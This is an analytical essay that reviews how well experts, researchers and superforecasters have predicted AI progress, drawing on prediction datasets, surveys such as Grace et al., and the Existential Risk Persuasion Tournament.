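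Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. They agree with the objection that finding new drugs isn't the slow part, because trials take years and regulators require them for good reason. That objection answers the many technologists who say superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases. But Kapoor and colleagues think the discussion should also cover whether trials could be faster, for instance by doing more of the testing on computers, and which rules would have to change. On this view, the delay is partly a choice, and anyone forecasting AI's effects also has to forecast what regulators and hospitals will do.

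They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a machine can check and other tasks. A program can try a proof or a piece of code millions of times and learn from what passes, but it has no such test for whether a research question is worth asking. When they had AI agents do open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This result may not last, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

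Anthropic is a hard test of their view, because few organizations have adopted AI so eagerly. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Output per person rose, but human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees outside technical jobs would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they built tools to keep track of the agents. This supports the claim that people set the pace. It also shows how fast people can reorganize when they want to, since ten months earlier AI had written only about half of the company's merged code.

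The argument is hard to score because Kapoor and colleagues give no dates and no measure of how much more slowly institutions change than AI capabilities do. A skeptic could repeat it after almost any amount of change by pointing to whatever had not changed yet. It would be easier to check if Kapoor and colleagues named an industry, such as drug development, and said how many years would pass between AI being able to do most of the work and companies letting it.

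## What collections of dated predictions show

Gathering every dated prediction one can find and comparing whole groups is safer than picking out famous forecasts. The best-known attempt began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, then called the Singularity Institute. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for MIRI and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Only 95 of these implied a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's.

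Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed the 95 predictions and concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. That became their best-known result, but it came from a misread spreadsheet. Some of their other findings are more reliable.

### Turning statements into years

Hardly anyone in the collection gave both a year and a probability, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer in a survey. Some people gave dates only for weaker AI or superhuman AI. He left those dates unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common.

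These rules work well for I. J. Good's 1970 forecast of 1994, plus or minus ten years, which becomes 1994. But they would turn McCarthy's 1977 forecast of "five to 500 years" into the year 2229, which was surely not what he meant. As AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out, the rules could also place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though most speakers probably mean much the same by both.

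AI Impacts recorded two dates for each prediction instead of one. The first is the latest year by which the person implied that AI was still less likely than not, and the second is the earliest year by which they implied it was more likely than not. Someone who says "about 2045" gets 2045 for both, while someone who says "not by 2080" gets only the first. This method also produces some odd results, since someone who says AI will obviously exist by the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000. But the median hardly depends on the method, since Armstrong's was 2030 and AI Impacts got 2033 and 2037.

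### The cluster at 15 to 25 years

The predictions ranged over more than a century, but Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They mention the cynical explanation that such a date makes the forecaster's work sound important but is too far away to embarrass them during their career.

Muehlhauser offers a charitable explanation for predictions that AI is a few decades away. People with no real idea may say 10 to 50 years because anything sooner seems implausible without a clear path to the technology, and anything later seems overconfident. Anchoring on the number people usually give could have the same effect. AI Impacts finds only weak evidence that predictions cluster around 20 years, and little evidence that a bias caused the cluster.

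Always giving the same distance isn't necessarily foolish. Suppose someone thinks that AI has the same chance $p$ of arriving in any year. The median wait of $n$ years satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

so a 3.4% chance per year gives a wait of 20 years. This person could honestly say "twenty years" in 1980 and again in 2000, although two decades without AI should probably have lowered their estimate of $p$.

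The distance to the predicted date has changed over time, which a habit of saying "twenty years" can't explain. When Muehlhauser looked at a chart of predictions and surveys in 2016, the median date seemed to have moved later by about one year per calendar year. Since then, the dates have moved closer. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, found that all five types of expert it looked at had shortened their estimates in recent years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, which follows named people, shows that in 2023 and 2024 most of them chose earlier dates than they had before.

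### Failed predictions

By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions had passed. Armstrong and Sotala plotted the number of years between when each of these predictions was made and the date it gave. They saw much the same pattern as in the full set, and suspected that newer predictions contained the same errors.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By 2011, six of the nine predictions have failed, including all three ten-year predictions, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half the failures but only a third of the full set, even though the mix of predictions was the same each time. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines than the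 full set, and if they don't, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones.

AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, which all put it less than 30 years away, the overall median. If each prediction were equally likely to fall above or below the median, the chance of all six falling below it would be $(1/2)^6$, or less than 2%, so these early forecasters probably expected AI within fewer years than later forecasters did.

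### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

Another suspicion is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had reportedly plotted public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers and found that each forecaster's date fell around their seventieth birthday, but nobody kept her data.

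The MIRI collection doesn't fit the law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts measured the correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone predicted AI for the year they turned 80, the correlation would be close to −1, because each extra year of age would shorten the wait by a year. The actual correlation was −0.017. AI Impacts suggests that the law might still hold for predictions about copying minds, since that would save the forecaster's life more directly than human-level AI would.

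### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala reported that the predictions of 62 experts and 33 non-experts made almost identical graphs. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the pair had not compared experts with non-experts.

Her main clue was that their public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Eight columns recorded how the person had reached the prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority." As far as Grace could tell, "expert authority" covered both experts who gave a date from intuition alone and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. The label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33. These counts matched the paper's figures for experts and non-experts, so the authors must have read "expert authority" as "expert."

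As a result, an AI researcher who gave reasons could count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Brad Darrach, who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about the robot Shakey, was among the "experts," while the AI theorist Marcus Hutter was not. Brooks, Good, Kurzweil, Moravec and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups, because they had relied on authority alone in one case and on something else in another. Grace notes that this overlap makes agreement between the groups less surprising. But these repeat entries were only a little over a tenth of the data, and most of the other labels roughly matched real expertise.

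Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. He had coded the data, and a misunderstanding about what the codes meant led to a false conclusion in the paper. He added that Grace could catch the mistake only because the data were public.

He still thought experts were poor at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, for three other reasons: they disagree widely, many have already been wrong, and research on expertise suggests that this skill is very hard to acquire. The last reason seems the strongest. Weather forecasters make hundreds of forecasts and learn the next day whether it rained, but people predicting human-level AI get no such repeated feedback. Wide disagreement is weaker evidence. It means that many individuals are wrong, but the middle of the range could still be informative, as AI Impacts notes.

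None of the three reasons favors outsiders over insiders. Armstrong and Sotala wrote that every problem with expert judgment applies equally to non-experts, whom we already have less reason to trust.

### Four groups compared

Armstrong supplied a new comparison to replace the faulty one, and Grace published it with her correction. The new comparison separates researchers who work on general AI, meaning AI that can match people at almost anything, from other AI researchers. The median dates in the last column come from AI Impacts and cover only predictions made since 2000.

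| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | about 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

In these figures, people who work on general AI expect it much sooner than other AI researchers do, and the "others," the group closest to outsiders, expect it latest. Futurists' predictions resemble those of the general-AI researchers, so insiders are not the only ones who predict early dates.

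The samples are tiny, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse." His percentages fit groups of just 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would make the 13% for "others" a single prediction. In the general-AI group, 7 of 13 predictions would fall in the 10-to-25-year range, compared with 6 of 22 in the other group of researchers. Randomly shuffling those 35 predictions between the two groups would give the general-AI group seven or more of the 13 in that range about 11% of the time. Chance could easily account for the difference, although the median dates differ in the same direction.

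### Who gets into the collection

AI Impacts removed survey results, duplicates and entries about other kinds of AI from the dataset and added a few predictions that the search had missed, which brought the total to 65. Muehlhauser found that 46 of these came from three sources: five from the field's founders, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

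These sources were close to MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, had been active on the mailing lists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI created. Kruel interviewed a varied group, including a historian and a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, but Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning would have found a rather different set of predictions. He came across several that the collection lacked.

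Even a perfect search would find only the predictions people chose to publish. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates are more likely to appear in print. Someone who expects AI in ten years has a more urgent reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a century, and a publisher has more reason to be interested. People writing books about life in 2050 will mention AI if they expect it before then, but may not if they expect it in 2080.

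The original dataset also recorded only one side of some disagreements. It counted Kurzweil's side of his bet with Mitchell Kapor as a prediction but left out Kapor's. In another case, researchers had apparently asked a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The dataset recorded the people who chose "within 70 years" as predicting 70 years and left out the rest. AI Impacts has tried to correct such entries.

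Collections of dated predictions are especially likely to leave out outside skeptics. A claim like Taube's, that machine intelligence is impossible, has no date, so it can't be among the 95 predictions however often people make it. A poll can include people who hold this view.

The six predictions from before 1980 all put AI less than 30 years away, but in a 1972 poll, 46 of 63 experts chose 50 years or longer. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a note written on Sotala's behalf, lists the poll's results. The poll apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years, which may have pushed some answers later, but it is still hard to believe that the six predictions represented the views of most experts at the time.

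To estimate the size of this effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with seven surveys of roughly similar people. The survey's median fell within the range of the statements in three cases, was 23, 11 and 7 years later in three others, and was 2 years earlier in one. AI Impacts concludes that public statements give dates something like a decade earlier than surveys do, though elsewhere it calls the gap "less than a decade". The estimate is rough, partly because Kruel's interviews are in both sets. The gap may also be larger than this, since a public statement can refer to a later year than the one the speaker considers most likely.

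Newer collections have the same problem. *2025 in AI predictions*, from jessicata's yearly series, found that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated progress. But it warned that people who publish notable near-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most progress.

### Differences without a winner

A real difference between two groups' predictions can arise because one group knows more, or because people joined it based on what they already believed. Among 100 people who understand AI equally well, guesses about when it will arrive might run from 10 to 100 years. If the 20 most hopeful become researchers, the profession will expect AI early even though its members know no more than the other 80. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* says something like this probably happens, and that it could explain at most roughly the gap of about two decades between general-AI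 researchers and other AI researchers. But it acknowledges that expertise could also produce the gap, and the predicted dates alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

Collections of dated predictions also cannot show which group was right. The general-AI researchers' median date for human-level AI was 2033, and that of the "others" was 2101. The researchers' median will prove closer if human-level AI arrives in 2040, but the others' will if it arrives in 2090. Until it arrives, a prediction can be proved wrong only when its date passes, so the groups that predict the earliest dates will accumulate misses first, even if they turn out to be closest.

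## Surveys of AI researchers checked against events

Surveys reach researchers who would never publish a forecast of their own. They can also ask about achievements much smaller than human-level AI, such as folding laundry or winning at poker, so some of the answers can be checked within a few years. This makes surveys better evidence of what insiders as a group expected than collected statements are.

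### RAND's experts in 1964

An early study of this kind, Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), covered many subjects besides computers, and one of its six panels was on automation. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 experts for the RAND Corporation, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and some of the reasons for them, and then answer again. Answering separately keeps a persuasive speaker from swaying the group.

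The experts expected that by 1984 automatic translation would be in use and computers would be making some decisions for managers. They expected that by 2000 robots would be doing many menial jobs and a machine would be able to score above 150 on a standard IQ test printed in English. No such machine existed in 2000, and no program could answer ordinary questions on almost any subject until the language models of the 2020s.

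Bauman's RAND retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), counted automated translators among the predictions that came true. This is generous, because good translation arrived decades after 1984. The experts also underestimated the speed of some changes. They expected the world to have 8 billion people by 2100, and it already had 7.8 billion by 2020.

### The 1972 poll

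The first known survey about human-level AI dates from 1972. Donald Michie, who had defended the field against Lighthill, published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later.

These answers make the famous optimists look unusual, since only about a quarter of the computer scientists were as hopeful as Minsky in 1967 or Good in 1970. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, also thought the computer scientists didn't seem especially optimistic for people working so early in the field's history. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) ran a Delphi study of AI experts at about the same time and, in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, described machines as "still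 remote" from the complexity of human thought.

Michie wrote little about how the poll was done, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it isn't clear whether he ran it himself. By 1972 researchers had seen several confident forecasts fail, so the same people might have given earlier dates in 1960. But the poll still shows that Simon and Minsky did not speak for the whole field by the early 1970s.

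When Grace wrote about the poll in 2015, almost three quarters of the answers could still come true. The fifty years ended in 2022, so only the 42% who gave the latest answer were right. They were the most cautious insiders and the largest group.

### Thirty-two tasks

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the most useful survey for checking insiders' forecasts in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Se-dol, and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied, about one in five.

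Besides human-level AI, the questions covered 32 tasks, from beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds to writing a best-selling novel. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year, even if none wanted to. Some researchers gave the years by which they thought a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within a set number of years. Each researcher saw only some of the tasks, and a few tasks got answers from fewer than 30 people.

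Levermore (2023) graded the answers that researchers had given as years. He wrote in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, and subtracted a year from that period because a laboratory could take up to a year to achieve a task once it was feasible. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, though he thought the true number could be from 7 to 15. The researchers' answers implied that AI would have done about 9.

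Their Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to every question. Levermore then checked whether they would have done better by expecting faster or slower progress overall.

| Change to every predicted wait | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| Divided by 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Divided by 1.5 | 0.29 |

The researchers were about right on the overall pace, then, and Levermore concluded that they had done a fairly good job. But the score itself is less impressive than it looks. Since 10 of the 32 tasks had happened, someone who gave each of them a 31% chance would have scored

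$$\frac{10}{32}\times\frac{22}{32}\approx 0.21,$$

the same as the researchers. Nobody could have known the 31% in advance, so this is a demanding comparison. Still, it means that their judgments about particular tasks added almost nothing to what a good guess at the total would have achieved.

Some of the error comes from Levermore's method. If researchers gave a task a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten, he counted their forecast at five and a half years as 10%, though they presumably meant something higher. He counted six of the ten completed tasks at 10%, and those six account for about 70% of the total error. He acknowledges that this rounding is unfair to the researchers.

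The researchers had some idea of which tasks AI would master first. When Levermore randomly reassigned their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. He did this only once, and the average score over all possible reassignments is better, at about 0.27. AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in writing and programming, and slower in games and robotics.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same survey by comparing each task's 50% date with the year AI first did it. He found that the researchers' dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six. Only one task fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players by 2022, and it had not.

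The two graders sometimes disagreed about what AI had done. Alexander decided that AI could write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year the researchers had given, whereas Levermore marked this task as not yet done. Neither had an official test to go by. But both found that the researchers had been neither too hopeful nor too cautious overall, and Alexander called their accuracy "mind-boggling."

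### The same questions in 2022

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and a similar group of researchers. This time Alexander found that AI had achieved nine tasks sooner than the researchers expected and none later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved by then.

The count of nine early tasks and no late ones is partly a result of timing. Alexander was writing in 2023, and the earliest 50% date the researchers gave for any task was 2024, so no task could be late yet. The eight tasks that came before their 10% dates are better evidence, because if the researchers had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks would ever have come that early. However, the eight are not independent, because ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine early tasks.

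AI had already done some of the tasks when the researchers answered. They expected AI to become good enough in 2027 to win the World Series of Poker, but in 2019 the program Pluribus had beaten top poker players, including a winner of that tournament. They also expected AI to write simple sorting programs and group pictures of unfamiliar objects in 2025, but it had done both in 2021.

The researchers may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. Alexander tests this explanation with five tasks that ChatGPT was the first AI to do. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended, so AI could not yet do these tasks when the researchers answered. They expected the tasks to take between four and ten years.

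Alexander's grading is not quite consistent. His table for the 2016 survey lists AI as already able to transcribe speech as well as a person and to show a filmed scene from a new angle, but his table for the 2022 survey lists both as not yet done. Counting both as done would make the researchers surveyed in 2022 look worse, since they had predicted 2027 for each.

### Why similar answers did well once and badly later

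On many questions, researchers in 2022 predicted about the same number of years as they had in 2016, so their predicted dates moved later. The clearest example is answering simple factual questions better than an expert who can search the internet. In 2016 they expected this to take five years, until 2021, and in 2022 they expected it to take another four and a half, until late 2026. By Alexander's grading it happened in 2022, which made the first forecast one year too early and the second more than four years too late.

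Alexander measured how far the predicted dates moved for all 32 tasks. If researchers had kept predicting the same calendar years, the dates would not have moved, and if they had kept predicting the same number of years to wait, every date would have shifted by six years. The median shift was three years. He suspects that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable for an easy, medium or hard task, perhaps by anchoring on customary numbers.

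If so, the good result from 2016 was partly luck. "Five to ten years" was a good answer for many language tasks in 2016 but too long in 2022, when the same tasks were months away or already done. Levermore's grading can't be used to check this because it covers only one starting date.

The researchers did respond to progress in some areas. They moved their date for a best-selling novel from 2046 to 2032, and their dates for the two mathematics tasks became more than twenty years earlier. But in 2022 they still mistakenly placed the easier language tasks several years away.

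### Mathematics by the end of 2026

In 2016, researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance of doing each of 28 of the 32 tasks by 2026. The other four, which they considered the hardest, were deciphering a newly discovered language, writing a best-seller, matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, and proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. AI has now done both of the mathematical tasks.

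The Putnam is a difficult mathematics contest for university students in the United States and Canada. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI a 10% chance of matching the top entrants by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. The 50% date was 26 years too late. Researchers surveyed in 2022 came much closer, with a 50% date of 2027.

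In the 2016 survey, the forecast date for AI proving theorems was 2066. The task required AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also to come up with the theorems. By 2026 AI systems had found and proved major new results, forty years ahead of that date and eleven years ahead of the date from the 2022 survey. A strict grader might object that people still choose many of the problems, or that a run of famous results doesn't yet show that AI can do this routinely. Even if it took five more years to settle those objections, the 2016 forecast would be 35 years too late.

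However, the researchers had not ruled this out, since they gave the theorems a 10% chance by 2026. Grace and colleagues also combined these answers with those of researchers who gave probabilities, and got somewhat earlier dates of 34 years for the Putnam and 43 for the theorems. Using those dates would reduce the errors only slightly.

These errors are much larger than any that Levermore or Alexander could find in 2023, and they are too pessimistic, whereas Simon expected his theorem too soon. In 2016 researchers thought AI would probably take another fifty years to prove top-level theorems, but it took about ten.

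### Robots

Researchers were too optimistic, however, about the one physical task whose predicted date had passed. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee by late 2021. Neither Levermore nor Alexander, who graded the forecasts, thought a robot could do this in early 2023, and researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a new date of 2027. The other two physical tasks were to assemble any Lego set and to beat the fastest runners over five kilometers of city streets. Researchers had given each a 50% chance of happening by 2026, so neither could be late yet when the forecasts were graded.

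Rodney Brooks's remark about the low productivity of humanoid robots suggests that robots are still well behind, but it is only indirect evidence about laundry, because a robot that folds clothes doesn't have to be humanoid. RAND's experts were also too optimistic about robots in 1964, when they expected them to do many menial jobs by 2000.

In both 2016 and 2022, researchers expected AI to master laundry and Angry Birds long before it could prove theorems. In 2022, they expected Angry Birds soonest of all the tasks. They may have been judging partly by how hard people find each one. For the 2022 survey, Alexander found almost no relationship between the order in which researchers expected AI to master tasks and the order in which it did (a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2).

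### The wording of the question

Researchers' dates for human-level AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2016 survey, most respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answer gave this a 50% chance by 2061. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined answer didn't reach a 50% chance until 2138.

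The date for occupations was 77 years later than the date for tasks, although the two questions are nearly identical, since an occupation is made up of tasks. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, because some tasks are not part of any job. The question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs, which may have led researchers to picture a surgeon or a truck driver and think of more obstacles.

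Researchers' forecasts also depend on whether they give a year or a probability. For human-level AI, those who gave years typically put the 50% point 40 years away, while those who gave probabilities typically gave a 30% chance within 40 years. Levermore found a similar gap for writing a top-forty song, where researchers who gave years put the 50% point ten years away and those who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at 27.5%. But of ten tasks he checked, only five had later dates when researchers gave probabilities, while three had the same dates and two had earlier ones.

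RAND had run into this problem in 1964. Between the second and fourth questionnaires, the median predicted date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 1983. Gordon and Helmer had made the wording more precise, and they suspected that this was one reason the answers changed. They could not be sure, because the panel also included some different experts by then.

Alexander argues that many AI researchers had never thought about human-level AI in these terms, so they made up an answer on the spot. This is only partly true of the 2016 respondents. A third said they had thought about the subject little or very little, but 39% said a lot or a great deal.

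A survey's result also depends on how researchers combine the answers. The same 2016 survey produced three dates for when AI could write a best-selling novel. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave 2049. The median of the answers given as years was 2046. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used medians to combine the curves and got 2059.

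### How the date for human-level AI moved

Later surveys asked about human-level AI again, so it is possible to follow the date over time.

| Survey | People who answered | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines to do every task hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The 2019 figure is not strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues used an easier definition, requiring machines to beat the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That should have produced an earlier date, so the researchers surveyed in 2019 may have been slightly more cautious than those surveyed in 2016.

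Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier responses. The group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people, the change was not statistically significant. Questioning the same people again helps separate changes of mind from changes in who replies, and expert panels that began in 2025 now do this regularly.

The date then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier, and the dates for most of the 32 tasks also moved earlier. The 2023 survey covered more conferences than the previous one, so a different mix of respondents may explain some of the change. But ChatGPT and GPT-4, both released between the two surveys, are the obvious explanation for most of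 it.

The forecast shifted by 13 years in little more than a year, which suggests that most researchers had not expected the progress in language models. This fits their poor forecasts for the language tasks in 2022. The 2047 forecast could also be wrong, since researchers could have overreacted to ChatGPT.

The figure of 2047 also leaves out how much researchers disagree. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the individual answers from 2023. On the question about tasks, the typical researcher who gave years put a 50% chance 20 years away, while the typical answer among those who gave probabilities did not reach 50% until 40 years. On the question about occupations, many answers implied that full automation by 2100 was either almost certain or almost impossible.

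Adamczewski found that people quote the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations. When he combined the two questions and used medians, the 50% date became 2073, though he isn't confident that medians are the better method. His point about quotation is strong, because an optimist can cite 2047, a skeptic can cite 2116, and both can truthfully say that the date comes from the largest of these surveys.

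### Who expects AI sooner?

Some of the largest differences are between groups of insiders. In 2016, researchers who had gone to university in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Grace and colleagues found no such divide by seniority or citation count, which suggests that experience in the field may not have given people a clearer view of when human-level AI would arrive.

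Interest in general AI matters more. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Those at a conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates, and were more certain of them, than those at the two broader conferences. A 2012 survey produced a median of 2040, but more than 40% of its answers came from groups interested in general AI. It also set a lower bar, since machines only had to work in most professions as well as a typical person.

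Outsiders sometimes expect faster progress than insiders do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a survey by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who asked experts and non-experts when they expected human-level AI. The median answer was 2065 among 200 AI researchers, 2061 among 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among 548 non-experts. The non-experts also expected AI to threaten more occupations over the next two decades than the experts did.

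This is the opposite of the pattern in the collection of published predictions, but the outsiders there were only a handful of people interested enough in the subject to publish a date. Walsh's non-experts were hundreds of ordinary readers, who were outsiders but not outside skeptics. They were not typical of the public either, because Walsh recruited them through an online article about Libratus, a program that had just beaten professional poker players.

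## Tournaments and panels that compare experts with generalist forecasters

A fair comparison of insiders with generalist forecasters requires asking both groups the same questions and checking their answers against the outcomes. Walsh asked both groups the same questions, but about a date decades away, so the answers can't be checked yet. Since 2021, several tournaments and panels have covered events only a few years ahead, and some have included generalists with proven records.

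### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats to humanity. The tournament had 172 questions, some about 2024 and some about 2100.

Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes a four-stage process in which people worked in teams to refine their probabilities and written reasons. The organizers rewarded accuracy and explanations that helped others forecast better. Answers to distant questions, such as those about 2100, can't be checked in time to award prizes, so the organizers used "reciprocal scoring" for these, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

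The organizers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI in the long run, and that four months of argument changed neither side's views much.

One question was when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to expose it as a machine, and also do well on expert questions, programming problems and an old video game. The median answer was 2060 among the superforecasters and 2046 among the AI experts. During the tournament, the spread of answers shrank by 38% among the superforecasters but grew by 35% among the AI experts.

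Some of the long-range answers are inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance of this happening before 2100. The second chance can't be smaller, since every year before 2070 is also before 2100. The forecasts for the next few years are a better test of skill. Participants stopped updating them on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

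### Four AI results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. The clearest AI results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* are three scores on language model benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each outcome.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
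|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest problems in mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exams from high school to postgraduate level) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold, which AI reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off each time. If the first three figures are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated group should average about 50% on such questions over the long run. Neither group was close, so the experts were more accurate but still wrong.

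The two groups' Brier scores on the olympiad question differ little. The experts' 8.6% scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95, both very poor. But someone offering bets at these probabilities would have given odds against a gold medal of about 11 to 1 using the experts' forecast and 42 to 1 using the superforecasters', and would have lost about four times as much with the superforecasters' odds for the same stake.

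Hadshar's "domain experts" on AI questions include only AI specialists, and there were very few of them. Nine forecast when an AI system would pass the Turing test, and five gave the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that human-level AI exists. The median of those five was 9%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters. On some questions about the cost and efficiency of training AI, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* combines the forecasts of all the experts because so few AI specialists had answered.

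If the groups for the four results were about as small, one or two confident people could have moved the expert median a long way. The specialists had also signed up for a tournament about threats to humanity, so they may have expected faster progress than the typical researcher who publishes at a machine-learning conference. Some AI specialists are also not insiders, because they study the technology's risks without building it.

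### Climate and the simple rules

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The institute called this result "performance parity" in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

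Experts made larger errors than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000.

In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. AI specialists may have given higher probabilities because they understood language models better. Or people who work on a technology may generally expect more from it, and AI happened to be the one that advanced quickly. A handful of questions, several of them about the same language models, is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

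The typical participant did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute explains that the rules did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

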